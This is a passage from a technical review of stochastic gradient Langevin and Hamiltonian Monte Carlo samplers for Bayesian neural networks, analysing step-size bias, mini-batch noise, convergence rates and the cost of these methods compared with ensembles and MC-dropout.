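This variance is about 5% larger than the posterior variance when αλ = 0.1 and 0.5% larger when αλ = 0.01. Both errors remain in the limit of infinitely many samples.

Smaller steps have a price. Successive draws have a correlation of ρ = 1 − αλ, and draws s steps apart have a correlation of ρˢ. The autocorrelation time is the number of steps that tell us as much about the mean as one independent draw:

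$$1+2\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}\rho^s=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

It is 19 steps for αλ = 0.1 and 199 for αλ = 0.01. Reducing the limit error by a factor of ten therefore makes the chain about ten times slower. (Some researchers leave out the factor of 2 in front of the sum, which gives 10 and 100 steps.)

At αλ = 1 the draws are independent, but their variance is twice what it should be. This chain would have a perfect effective sample size, because that measures only how correlated the draws are. The review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) shows the same problem in a test of four Langevin chains, run with noisy gradients on a two-dimensional target for 10,000 iterations each, with step sizes from 0.001 to 1. The largest step gave the highest effective sample size, but its draws were too spread out. A step of 0.1 came closest to the target, and the smallest steps did not cover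 it within the 10,000 iterations.

### Noise from mini-batches

Mini-batches add a second source of noise. If the gradient estimate has variance V, each step adds α²V to the variance of the weight as well as the intended 2α, and the long-run variance becomes

$$v=\frac{1+\alpha V/2}{\lambda\,(1-\alpha\lambda/2)}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) gives the same expression for λ = 1. The extra factor is close to 1 only if αV/2 is small, and V can be very large because scaling by N/n magnifies the differences between batches. If the per-example gradients have variance s, then V = N²s/n.

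To give a sense of scale, the table shows the long-run variance of the weight in the one-weight regression from the comparison of ensembles and dropout, with αλ = 0.1. Every input is 1 or −1 and the residuals have variance 1, so s = 1 and λ = N + 1. The last two columns use batches of 10 points drawn with replacement. The final column also omits the added noise, so it shows plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

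| N | Exact posterior | SGLD, full gradients | SGLD, batches of 10 | SGD, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0104 | 0.0156 | 0.0052 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0063 | 0.0053 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00011 | 0.0054 | 0.0053 |

With 10,000 data points, SGLD's variance is more than 50 times too large, and nearly all of it comes from minibatch noise. Its spread stops shrinking as more data are added, as does that of MC-dropout with a fixed dropout rate.

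In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) proved that this happens whenever U is strongly convex (its curvature is bounded away from zero) and the step is proportional to 1/N, which was the usual choice in practice. The spread of SGLD's samples then stays above a positive constant as N grows, and their long-run distribution resembles that of SGD. In a logistic regression with two weights and up to 100,000 points, the distance between the average draw and the posterior mode shrank in proportion to 1/N with full gradients, but levelled off for both SGLD and SGD.

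One remedy is to use smaller steps or larger batches, but this cancels the computational savings from mini-batches. In the one-weight regression, keeping the gradient noise's contribution to 5% requires αλ ≈ 0.1n/N for small batches. The autocorrelation time is then about 20N/n steps, or 20 epochs for any small batch size, compared with 19 epochs for the chain with full gradients and αλ = 0.1. Mini-batches therefore reduce the computation per step but not the computation per accurate independent draw. Welling and Teh, who conceded that the method is "not a silver bullet", similarly concluded that at the largest step for which the added noise dominates, crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps, or one pass through the data.

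Brosse and colleagues recommend control variates, which reduce V directly. The method first finds the mode θ* of the posterior by ordinary training. Every later step subtracts each example's gradient at θ* from its gradient at the current weights, so only the difference contributes noise. In the one-weight regression, this difference is the same for all examples, so the noise disappears. In their tests on a larger logistic regression, the variance of the gradient estimate grew in proportion to N with control variates and to N² without them. However, a neural network's posterior has many modes, and θ* helps only while the chain stays near it.

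SGLD's limit error depends on the shape of the gradient noise as well as its variance V. Paulin and Whalley measured this error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They proved that the error is proportional to the step size α if the noise has a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails. Without that condition, they could guarantee only an error proportional to √α. They also constructed a noise that is nearly always zero but has rare, large spikes. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and V = 4, Gaussian gradient noise moves SGLD's long-run distribution by about 0.01 from where full gradients would put it, whereas spiked noise of the same variance can move it by up to 0.14. A few unusual training examples with very large gradients could have a similar effect in practice. The theorem assumes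 that U is strongly convex, so for a neural network it describes at best the neighbourhood of one solution.

### Step-size schedules and which draws to keep

Welling and Teh dealt with the gradient noise by shrinking the step size α over time. As α falls, the variance of the added noise falls in proportion to α and that of the gradient noise in proportion to α², so the gradient noise eventually becomes negligible. They required the sum of the steps to be infinite, so the chain can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares to be finite, so the total gradient noise stays bounded. A typical schedule is α_t = a(b + t)^(−γ) with γ between 0.5 and 1. The method behaves like ordinary training early in the run and becomes a sampler later, without any change to the code.

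They tested this on a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. The run used batches of a single point and made 10,000 passes through the data, or a million updates. The estimated posterior closely matched the true one, including both peaks.

As the steps shrink, the chain slows down, so late draws are nearly identical. To compensate, Welling and Teh weight each draw by its step size when they average. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) reports that even with the best schedule, the error after K steps falls only as K^(−1/3), compared with K^(−1/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo averages. Practitioners therefore often shrink the steps up to a point and then hold them constant, which keeps the chain moving but leaves some error however many steps are run.

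The first draws depend on where the chain started, so users usually discard them as burn-in. In the quadratic example, a chain that starts ten standard deviations from the centre takes about 44 steps to bring its expected position within a tenth of a standard deviation of the centre when αλ = 0.1, and about 458 steps when αλ = 0.01. Starting from a trained network shortens the burn-in.

Users also thin the chain, keeping only every k-th set of weights, because each set kept adds to storage and prediction time, and neighbouring sets are nearly identical. Thinning discards some information, but not much if k is below the autocorrelation time. Welling and Teh thinned the draws in one experiment and noticed no difference when they kept them all. If M counts only the sets kept, the same M can involve very different amounts of computation. For example, 100 sets may come from 100 consecutive steps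 or from 100,000 steps.

Unlike a quadratic, a network's posterior has many basins, and small steps can take extremely long to cross the barriers between them. Zhang and colleagues proposed cyclical step sizes in 2020 to address this. Each cycle begins with large steps, which can carry the weights into a new basin, and ends with small steps, while the sampler collects draws. A handful of cycles does not ensure that the basins appear in proportion to their posterior mass, and ensembles share this weakness. Sommer and Rügamer argue that exploring basins one after another becomes inefficient in high dimensions, and they prefer to run parallel chains from separately trained networks.

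### Directions with different curvature

A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, but plain SGLD uses one step size for all of them. Suppose the curvature λ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size α of 0.001, αλ is 0.1 in the steep direction, so the variance there is 5% too large. In the shallow direction αλ is only 0.001, and the autocorrelation time is 1,999 steps. A larger step size would shorten that time but increase the variance error in the steep direction. The posterior is wide in the shallow directions, so much of the epistemic uncertainty may come from the directions that the chain explores most slowly.

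Preconditioning gives each direction a suitable step size. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix P and gives the added noise covariance 2αP, so that the two flows still cancel. In the example, P would have diagonal entries of 0.01 and 1, and α = 0.1 would then give both directions an autocorrelation time of 19 steps. For networks, P is usually diagonal and computed from running averages of squared gradients, as in the optimiser RMSprop. Scale-adapted SGHMC, a popular baseline, works this way. If P changes as the weights move, exact sampling requires an extra correction term. Large-scale methods normally omit this term because it takes too much computation, as Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*

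### Momentum and friction

SGLD moves in a random walk, which HMC avoids by keeping its momentum from step to step. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) showed that HMC fails with mini-batches if it simply replaces the full gradient with the estimate ĝ and skips the accept-or-reject test. The gradient noise adds energy that nothing removes, so the distribution keeps spreading out. One of the paper's simulations used U = θ²/2, steps of ε = 0.1 and gradient noise of variance V = 4. Each step then adds ε²V/2 = 0.02 to the average energy, or about 300 over 15,000 steps, whereas the average energy should be 1. Drawing a fresh momentum every so often limits the growth, but the resulting distribution is still wrong. An accept-or-reject test would correct this, but would need the full dataset and would reject most long trajectories.

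Chen and colleagues added friction to remove the extra energy. Their method, SGHMC, keeps a velocity v alongside the weights and repeats two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+v,\qquad v\leftarrow(1-c)\,v-\eta\,\hat g(\theta)+\mathcal N\big(0,\,2(c-\hat b)\eta\,I\big).$$

Here η is the learning rate, c is the friction, and b̂ is an estimate of b = ηV/2, the part of the required noise that the mini-batches already supply. Without the last term, the update is SGD with momentum 1 − c, so practitioners can reuse familiar settings. With c = 1 and b̂ = 0, the full update is exactly SGLD with α = η. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* points out that friction also makes old gradient errors fade geometrically. With c = 0.1, an error from 20 steps ago has only 12% of its original influence on the velocity.

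For the quadratic, one can solve for the long-run variance in the same way as before. With b̂ = 0 it is

$$v_\theta=\frac{1+\eta V/(2c)}{\lambda\left(1-\dfrac{\eta\lambda}{2(2-c)}\right)}.$$

With full gradients, c = 0.1 and ηλ = 0.01, SGHMC has a variance that is 0.26% too large and an autocorrelation time for the mean of about 20 steps. SGLD with αλ = 0.1 has nearly the same autocorrelation time, but its variance is 5% too large. Momentum therefore reduces the discretization error by a factor of about 20 at equal speed.

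SGHMC does not reduce the error from mini-batches. With the same settings, the gradient noise inflates the variance by 0.05V/λ in both SGHMC and SGLD. In the one-weight regression with 1,000 points and batches of 10, SGHMC's variance is 6.0 times too large and SGLD's is 6.3 times too large.

Subtracting b̂ can remove this error, but only if b is no larger than c, because the noise the sampler adds cannot have negative variance. With batches of 10, b is about 0.5, so the correction is impossible at c = 0.1. With batches of 100, b is about 0.05, so the sampler should add half the usual noise, and the gradient noise supplies the rest. Even then, b̂ must be accurate, because an estimate 20% too low would leave the variance about 10% too large. In a large network, b̂ is usually a diagonal approximation at best. Chen and colleagues set b̂ to zero in their neural-network experiment and relied on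 a small learning rate.

They also compared SGHMC with SGLD on a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, whose curvatures differ by a factor of 19. Over five step-size settings with ten million draws each, SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately and had much shorter autocorrelation times. Momentum should help most on this kind of target. The gradient noise had a variance of only 1, so the experiment did not test large values of V.

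### Betancourt's objection to subsampling

*The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling* (Betancourt, 2015) argues that no such correction can preserve what makes HMC efficient. HMC's trajectories are long and smooth because they follow the contours of the energy defined by the full dataset. A trajectory computed from a subset of the data follows the contours of a different energy. Reducing the step size makes the trajectory follow those contours more accurately, but does not bring it closer to the correct ones.

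Betancourt's example estimates the mean of 500 points with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a posterior standard deviation of about 0.09. If a trajectory uses a random batch of 10 points, its centre is typically about 0.6 from the true one, or seven posterior standard deviations. Even with half the data in the batch, the typical shift is about one posterior standard deviation. Betancourt also showed in simulations that the problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

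Drawing a new batch at every step lets some of the errors average out, but they cancel completely only if the trajectory uses every batch equally often. In Betancourt's view, SGHMC's friction controls the bias by preventing long trajectories, so the sampler goes back to diffusing. He concluded that subsampling suits "tall" data, where a small batch contains nearly the same information as the whole set, but is unlikely to work with "wide" data, where the model is complex relative to the amount of data. Many neural networks are closer to the wide case. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) accepts the criticism of naive subsampling and proposes two versions that are more careful.

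In a partial reply, Sommer and Rügamer argue that discretization error is often a minor problem for neural networks if the step is small enough, because a poor starting point and too few draws usually cause larger errors. They add that an accept-or-reject test could do harm, since it may reject nearly every proposal in high dimensions. The quadratic example supports them on discretization, with an error of only 5% at αλ = 0.1 and less with momentum. But Betancourt's objection is about subsampling, and in the one-weight regression with 1,000 points and batches of 10, the subsampling error is about 100 times larger. To meet that objection, mini-batch samplers need either very small steps or a better way to handle the gradient noise.

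### Newer ways to handle the gradient noise

Betancourt noted that the bias vanishes if a trajectory uses every batch once in some order and then again in reverse. He saw little use for this in HMC, because each trajectory then needs the full dataset twice. *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a sampler with friction and no accept-or-reject test. This sampler can save weights at any step, even partway through a sweep.

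1. Split the training set at random into batches.
2. Take one step with each batch in turn. A step consists of half a period of motion with friction and noise, a push from the batch's gradient, and another half period of motion.
3. Go through the same batches in reverse order, then make a new random split.

Over a full sweep the batch errors sum to nearly zero instead of building up like a random walk, and the reversed order cancels most of the error that depends on the ordering. The limit error of SGHMC is proportional to the step size, but Paulin and colleagues proved that with the symmetric sweep it is proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step therefore divides the error by four instead of two. In a one-dimensional test with two batches, drawing the batches without replacement worked about as well as the symmetric sweep, but they have no proof for that version.

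The theorem is of limited use for networks because it assumes strong convexity and its error bound grows quickly with the number of batches. This growth is consistent with Betancourt's remark that a whole sweep acts like one large step. To get closer to the theorem's conditions, Paulin and colleagues add a penalty on the distance from a trained solution, confine the chain to a box around that solution, and run one chain for each member of an ensemble. The samples therefore come from a narrowed version of the network's posterior around each solution, which introduces its own limit error.

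In microcanonical Langevin dynamics, the weights move at constant speed, and the gradient and the noise change only their direction. The energy function is chosen so that the path still spends the right amount of time in each region. Noise cannot speed the weights up, so no friction is needed. In continuous time, the long-run distribution is correct for any amount of noise, as long as the noise is equally strong in all directions. Sommer and colleagues asked whether mini-batch noise could replace the added noise entirely.

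Real mini-batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and Sommer and colleagues proved that this distorts the distribution. In a test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian, they measured the squared error of the estimated second moment, relative to the variance of the squared weight. The error was 0.003 when the noise was equal in all directions, but 0.245 when its strength differed between coordinates. With the unequal noise, SGLD had an error of 0.184 and SGHMC 0.186. They then rescaled each coordinate by a running estimate of its gradient noise, which reduced the error from 0.245 to 0.038. Although the rescaling treats coordinates separately, it also reduced the error from 0.502 to 0.055 when their noise was correlated. Even the improved version was far from exact, since the error with full gradients was 0.0001.

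## Theory of the error and the cost as the number of samples grows

The limit errors derived so far assume unlimited draws, but a real prediction averages only M of them. At small M, a method whose draws vary less can predict better than one whose q is closer to the posterior.

### The squared error of an averaged probability

Take one test input and one class. Let p* be the reference posterior's probability for that class, and let p̄ be the average of the probabilities from M sets of weights. Under the method's own q, a single draw gives a probability with mean m and standard deviation σ. The error p̄ − p* is the sum of p̄ − m and m − p*. Squaring it produces a cross term, which averages to zero because p̄ has mean m. This leaves

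$$\mathbb E(\bar p-p^*)^2=(m-p^*)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\bar p).$$

The first part is the squared limit error. For independent draws the variance is σ²/M. Draws from a chain are correlated, and if ρₛ is the correlation between draws s apart, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left[1+2\sum_{s=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac sM\right)\rho_s\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2\tau}{M},$$

where τ is the autocorrelation time, counted in kept draws. The approximation is good once M is well above τ. Writing b for m − p*, the expected squared error is therefore about b² + σ²τ/M, with τ = 1 for ensembles and MC-dropout.

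Korattikara, Chen and Welling (2013), in *Austerity in MCMC Land*, used this decomposition to argue against insisting on unbiased samplers. A sampler with no limit error is best given unlimited time, but when time is limited, some limit error is worth accepting if it allows enough extra draws. They wanted samplers to have a "bias-knob", which in SGLD is the step size.

An invented example shows how the ranking can change with M. Let the reference probability be 0.60. The ensemble's average tends to 0.57 and its members have a standard deviation of 0.30. MC-dropout tends to 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. An SGLD chain tends to 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and its kept draws have an autocorrelation time of 4. The expected squared errors are

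| M | MC-dropout: 0.0100 + 0.0225/M | Ensemble: 0.0009 + 0.09/M | Chain: 0.0001 + 0.36/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0145 | 0.0189 | 0.0721 |
| 10 | 0.0123 | 0.0099 | 0.0361 |
| 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0018 | 0.0037 |
| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |

MC-dropout has the lowest error up to M = 7, the ensemble from 8 to 337, and the chain from 338 onwards. In general, a method with limit error b₂ overtakes one with a larger limit error b₁ when M exceeds

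$$\frac{\sigma_2^2\tau_2-\sigma_1^2\tau_1}{b_1^2-b_2^2}.$$

The denominator can be tiny, so a small change in the value a method tends to can move some crossings a lot. If the ensemble tended to 0.58 instead of 0.57, the chain would need more than 900 draws to overtake it, while the ensemble would still overtake MC-dropout at M = 8. The ranking also differs between inputs. At an input where the reference probability is 0.50 and everything else is the same, MC-dropout has no limit error and is the best of the three at every M. For a whole test set, b² and σ²τ are averages over inputs.

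The formula is only approximate for the chain at small M. For a single draw it gives a variance of 0.36, but the actual variance is 0.09. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.6 and decays geometrically with lag, so that τ = 4, using the exact sum moves the last crossing from 338 to 335. For MC-dropout, the limit of 0.50 applies to one trained network, and adding dropout passes does not average out the variation between training runs.

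When errors are small, the expected KL divergence also falls like 1/M towards a floor. For two classes, KL(reference ‖ method) is roughly the squared error divided by 2p*(1 − p*), which is 0.48 in this example.

### Effective sample size

M correlated draws reduce the variance as much as M/τ independent ones, so their effective sample size is M/τ. Keeping more draws from a chain of fixed length puts them closer together, so τ rises with M. An example is a chain of 2,000 steps in which neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, as in the quadratic case with αλ = 0.1.

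| Steps between kept draws | M | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 78 |
| 10 | 200 | 97 |
| 5 | 400 | 103 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 105 |

Using 2,000 draws instead of 200 takes ten times as much compute per prediction but raises the effective sample size by only 9%. The effective sample size cannot exceed about 105, which is the number of steps divided by the autocorrelation time of 19 steps, and only a longer run raises this limit.

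Keeping every fifth step gives τ ≈ 3.9, close to the value for the chain in the invented example. With 2,000 steps, that chain's squared error cannot fall below 0.0001 + 0.09/105, or about 0.00096, however many draws the user keeps. This is slightly above the 0.0009 that the ensemble approaches. At large M, the chain has a lower error than the ensemble only if its length grows with M.

An estimate of τ from the run itself can be far too low when the posterior has several basins. Suppose a chain switches between two equally likely basins with probability 1/10,000 at each step. For any prediction that depends on the basin, the true autocorrelation time is about 10,000 steps. A run of 2,000 steps will usually stay in one basin, and the estimate will be much lower because none of the draws come from the other basin.

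Running several chains from separately trained networks helps with this, but the draws then fall into groups. Suppose each of C chains stays in its own basin and contributes S draws. Split the variance σ² into a part between basins and a part within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2\,\tau}{CS}.$$

With variances of 0.06 between basins and 0.03 within them, τ = 4, ten chains and 100 draws per chain, the variance of the estimate is 0.0061. About 15 independent draws would give the same variance as these 1,000. Doubling the number of chains halves it, but doubling the draws per chain barely changes it. The calculation assumes that the chains start in the basins in the right proportions. Otherwise, there is also a limit error.

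### Convergence rates for SGLD

A smaller step reduces SGLD's limit error but lengthens the autocorrelation time. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved that after K steps of constant size h, the mean squared error of an average is at most

$$C\left(h^2+\frac{1}{Kh}\right),$$

where the constant C depends on the batch size. The h² is the squared limit error, and 1/(Kh) is the variance, since the autocorrelation time is proportional to 1/h. The bound is smallest when h is proportional to K^(−1/3), and the mean squared error then falls as K^(−2/3). Reducing the typical error tenfold takes a step ten times smaller and 1,000 times as many steps. Independent draws from the correct distribution would achieve the same reduction with 100 times as many.

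For a Gaussian model with 1,000 data points and a fixed step size, Vollmer and colleagues calculated the exact error in SGLD's estimate of the second moment. The error fell and then levelled off as the number of samples grew, and it levelled off lower with larger batches. SGLD's estimate of the mean converged to the exact posterior mean in this model at any stable step size, so checking only the average weights would not have revealed the remaining error in the second moment.

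Shrinking the steps during the run does not improve the rate. In *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) proved that the weighted average converges to the correct value when the steps shrink. Suppose the step size after m steps is proportional to m^(−a). The random fluctuations shrink as m^(−(1−a)/2), and for a below 1/2 the remaining bias shrinks as m^(−a). The two balance at a = 1/3, which gives the K^(−1/3) rate for decreasing steps. In the theorem this is the rate of the error itself, although the abstract gives it as the rate of the mean squared error. The squared error therefore falls as K^(−2/3), as it does with the best constant step. Teh and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the shrinking steps rather than the mini-batches.

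Chen, Ding and Carin (2016), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators*, derived a mean squared error for SGHMC that falls as K^(−2/3) after K steps with the simplest numerical scheme and as K^(−4/5) with a more accurate, second-order one. At the faster rate, a tenfold smaller root mean squared error would take about 316 times as many steps. The faster rate is hard to reconcile with the quadratic example, where mini-batches inflate SGHMC's variance by a factor of 1 + ηV/(2c). If h is the time step of the simulated motion, η equals h² and c is proportional to h, so the excess variance is proportional to h however accurate the scheme is. The faster rate probably needs a method that also cancels the batch noise, such as the symmetric sweep through the batches.

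Paulin and Whalley count the steps needed to bring the distribution of the chain's current weights within a distance ε of the posterior. For a strongly convex U, the count grows roughly as 1/ε if the gradient noise has a finite fourth moment, and as 1/ε² otherwise. It also grows with the square root of the number of weights and with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. That many steps give one accurate draw, and an average needs about 1/ε² draws. If the fourth moment is finite, restarting the chain for each draw would therefore take about 1/ε³ steps in total, which agrees with the K^(−2/3) rate.

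Results that assume strong convexity do not apply to neural networks. *RELTA-SGLD* (2026) gives an error bound proportional to the step size for a class of nonconvex problems, and it allows gradients that are not smooth, as in ReLU networks, provided that the average gradient is well behaved. However, such a bound limits the chain's eventual error but not the time needed to reach it, which can be impractically long when high barriers separate the basins.

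The rates count steps, but steps with different batch sizes take different amounts of computation. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) compares SGLD with the full-gradient version at the same root-mean-square error ε, again assuming strong convexity. To leading order, full gradients take less computation only if the number of training examples, N, is below 1/ε and the batch is a small enough share of the data. For N = 50,000 and ε = 0.01, the paper's formulas give about 5,000,000 single-example gradients with full batches and 10,000 with batches of 100, leaving out constants and a shared logarithmic factor. Batches of 10 also need about 10,000, because the extra noise forces smaller steps. *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) had concluded that batch size makes no difference. Majka and colleagues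 attribute that conclusion to loose bounds.

The 500-fold saving has limited relevance for uncertainty, because ε is an absolute error here, while the posterior's width shrinks as 1/√N. With 50,000 examples, the posterior is already narrower than 0.01, up to a constant, so one draw is enough once the chain reaches it. Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires an error well below the posterior's width. By that standard, mini-batches saved nothing in the one-weight regression.

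### Why averaging lowers the log loss for any q

Held-out loss usually falls as M grows. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) show that this has a much more general cause than convergence to the Bayesian prediction, so a falling loss does not by itself show that the average is converging to that prediction. The result goes back to Marshall and Proschan (1965), and Mattei and Garreau prove it in three steps.

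1. Let p̄₋ⱼ be the average prediction with draw j left out. The average of all M draws is also the average of these M smaller averages.
2. If the loss L is convex, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

$$L(\bar p_M)\le\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(\bar p_{-j}).$$

3. Suppose the draws are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Every term on the right then has the same expected value as the loss with M − 1 draws, so the expected loss with M draws cannot be higher.

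The log loss, −log p̄(y), is convex in the averaged probabilities. The KL divergence from a fixed reference r to the averaged class distribution is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_y r(y)\log r(y)-\sum_y r(y)\log\bar p(y),$$

which is a constant plus a weighted sum of log losses, so its expected value cannot rise with M either. The same holds for the divergence in the other order, since p log p is also convex.

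The derivation doesn't use the posterior, and r can be any distribution. Suppose each MC-dropout pass in the invented example gives either 0.35 or 0.65, with equal chances. The expected KL from the reference of 0.60 is 0.067 for one pass, 0.044 for two and 0.020 with unlimited passes. The error falls even though the average prediction converges to 0.50 instead of 0.60. How well this limit matches the reference affects only the error that remains with unlimited passes.

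*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* separates the two parts with an exact identity:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\bar p)+\Delta,\qquad \Delta\ge 0.$$

The gain Δ is zero only if the draws agree. If held-out labels follow r, researchers can estimate Δ by comparing the log loss of the average with the mean log loss of its members. Estimating the other term, the error that the members share, requires a reference. *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* raises the question of whether SGLD's good results come from averaging slightly different models rather than from sampling the posterior faithfully. A falling loss curve cannot rule out the averaging explanation.

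The gains also shrink quickly. With independent draws, the Mth draw reduces the squared error by exactly σ²/(M(M − 1)). In the invented example, the ensemble's second member reduces it by 0.045 and its tenth by 0.001. The gains are even smaller when the draws have little spread. In one experiment, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* drew weights from a Gaussian fitted around one trained solution. Eight draws improved the held-out log-likelihood by 0.52% over the Gaussian's mean, and 64 draws by 0.65%.

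Ensemble members and dropout passes are exchangeable, but consecutive draws from a chain generally are not, and without exchangeability the loss can rise as samples are added. Mattei and Garreau's simplest case has two independent members and a third that duplicates one of them. The average of all three gives the duplicated member too much weight, and its expected loss is at least as high as that of the average of the first two. An SGLD chain can behave similarly if its step is too large. With αλ = 1.9 in the quadratic example, neighbouring draws have a correlation of −0.9 and tend to fall on opposite sides of the centre, so the variance of the average rises from 0.05σ² with two draws to 0.11σ² with three. Picking the M draws at random from a stored pool restores exchangeability, but their average converges to the pool's average, which may be far from the limit of q.

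### Accuracy and calibration can get worse

The proof needs a convex loss for each individual prediction, and accuracy is not convex. Mattei and Garreau trained a network with dropout to tell melanomas from benign skin lesions, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. The log loss fell steadily as they added dropout passes, while the accuracy had no clear trend. Accuracy rose on images for which the average of unlimited passes would be correct and fell on the others. This is because more passes make the prediction more likely to match the one that unlimited passes would give, right or wrong.

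Calibration error depends on how the predictions fall into confidence bins, so it is not a per-example loss, and averaging moves predictions between bins. The probability of the top class is a convex function of the prediction, so its expected value cannot rise with M. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the averaged prediction as its measure of total uncertainty. Entropy is a concave function of the prediction, so its expected value cannot fall with M. Averaging therefore makes predictions less confident on average, which improves calibration only if they were too confident to begin with.

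In a two-class example, each member independently predicts the correct class on 90% of inputs and always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated. With three members, the averaged prediction is right on 97.2% of inputs but has a mean confidence of only 82.8%, so the expected calibration error is 0.144. With unlimited members, the averaged prediction is always right with a confidence of 0.82, and the error is 0.18. The log loss improves from 0.325 for one member to 0.198 in the limit. If the members are instead overconfident and give their predicted class a probability of 0.99, the calibration error falls from 0.090 for one member to 0.070 for three, then rises to 0.108 in the limit. Calibration error can therefore fall and then rise as the number of members M grows, even though the log loss keeps improving.

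Estimates of epistemic uncertainty also depend on M. For M independent draws, the expected value of the disagreement term in the predictive variance is (1 − 1/M) times its limit as M grows. The term is therefore 80% of its limit on average for an ensemble of five and 90% for an ensemble of ten, even though both sample from the same q.

### Training epochs, stored weights and forward passes

Let E be the number of epochs needed to train one network. For a chain, let B be the number of epochs before the first useful draw, including any ordinary training, and let k be the number of epochs between kept draws.

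| Method | Training epochs | Stored sets of weights | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | ME | M | M |
| MC-dropout | E | 1 | M |
| SGLD or SGHMC, one chain | B + Mk | M | M |
| C chains with S draws each, M = CS | C(B + Sk) | M | M |

The formulas measure computation, not waiting time. Ensemble members can train in parallel on separate machines, but the steps of a single chain must run in sequence, and each additional chain needs its own burn-in. MC-dropout needs less computation for prediction if only the later layers use dropout, because the earlier layers then run only once per input. If 10% of the computation comes after the first dropout layer, ten passes take 1.9 times as much computation as one.

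Storing many draws is often practical. An image classifier with 11.2 million weights needs about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 1,000 draws need about 45 gigabytes of disk space. Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing most or all draws, except for extremely large networks, and compressing the collection later instead of thinning it. They consider prediction the main bottleneck.

A fair comparison of computation has to include start-up. *Information-Computation Inversion in Pseudo-Marginal MCMC* (2026) defines the squared error at a fixed budget that covers the sampler's initialisation and calibration, and excludes any step that finishes after the budget runs out. For SGLD and SGHMC, calibration would include searching for a workable step size, which can take many trial runs.

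Two methods can be matched on M, training or prediction time, and each choice gives a different comparison. In the invented example, E and B are both 100 epochs, and the chain keeps one draw per epoch unless stated otherwise. The table gives the expected squared errors.

| Condition | MC-dropout | Ensemble | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal M: 10 draws each | 0.0123 | 0.0099 | 0.0361 |
| Equal training: 500 epochs, any number of passes | 0.0100 | 0.0189 | 0.0010 |
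| Equal prediction time: 10 passes, any amount of training | 0.0123 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 |

At M = 10, the ensemble has the lowest error and the chain the highest, but the ensemble has used 1,000 epochs of training and the chain only 110. With 500 epochs each, the ensemble has only five members, while the chain has 400 draws and a far lower error. MC-dropout needs only 100 epochs and allows any number of passes, but more passes can't reduce its error below a fixed limit. If prediction is limited to ten passes but training is unlimited, the chain can run for longer and keep one draw every 20 epochs. Its draws are then almost independent, and after 300 epochs its error is slightly lower than the ensemble's.

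The chain's large lead under equal training requires 400 forward passes per new input, compared with five for the ensemble. That may be acceptable for a scientific analysis that makes a few thousand predictions. A service that makes millions a day would soon use more computation for prediction than for training, so the ten-pass comparison would be more relevant.

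## The toy experiment that compares all four methods

Theory gives the shape of each method's error curve but not its height, because no one can calculate the limit error of a real network. Measuring that error requires a problem small enough for a long HMC run. Gustafsson and colleagues ran ensembles, MC-dropout, SGLD and SGHMC on two such problems, with M between 8 and 256. The larger part of their paper, on depth maps and street scenes, compares only ensembles and MC-dropout.

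### Two small problems with an HMC reference

The regression problem is the 1,000-point sine curve described earlier. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.15/(1 + e^(−x)), which is about 20 times larger at the right end of the data, x = 3, than at the left end, x = −3. One network outputs the mean and a separate one outputs the log variance. Each has two hidden layers of 10 units, and together they have 282 weights, including biases.

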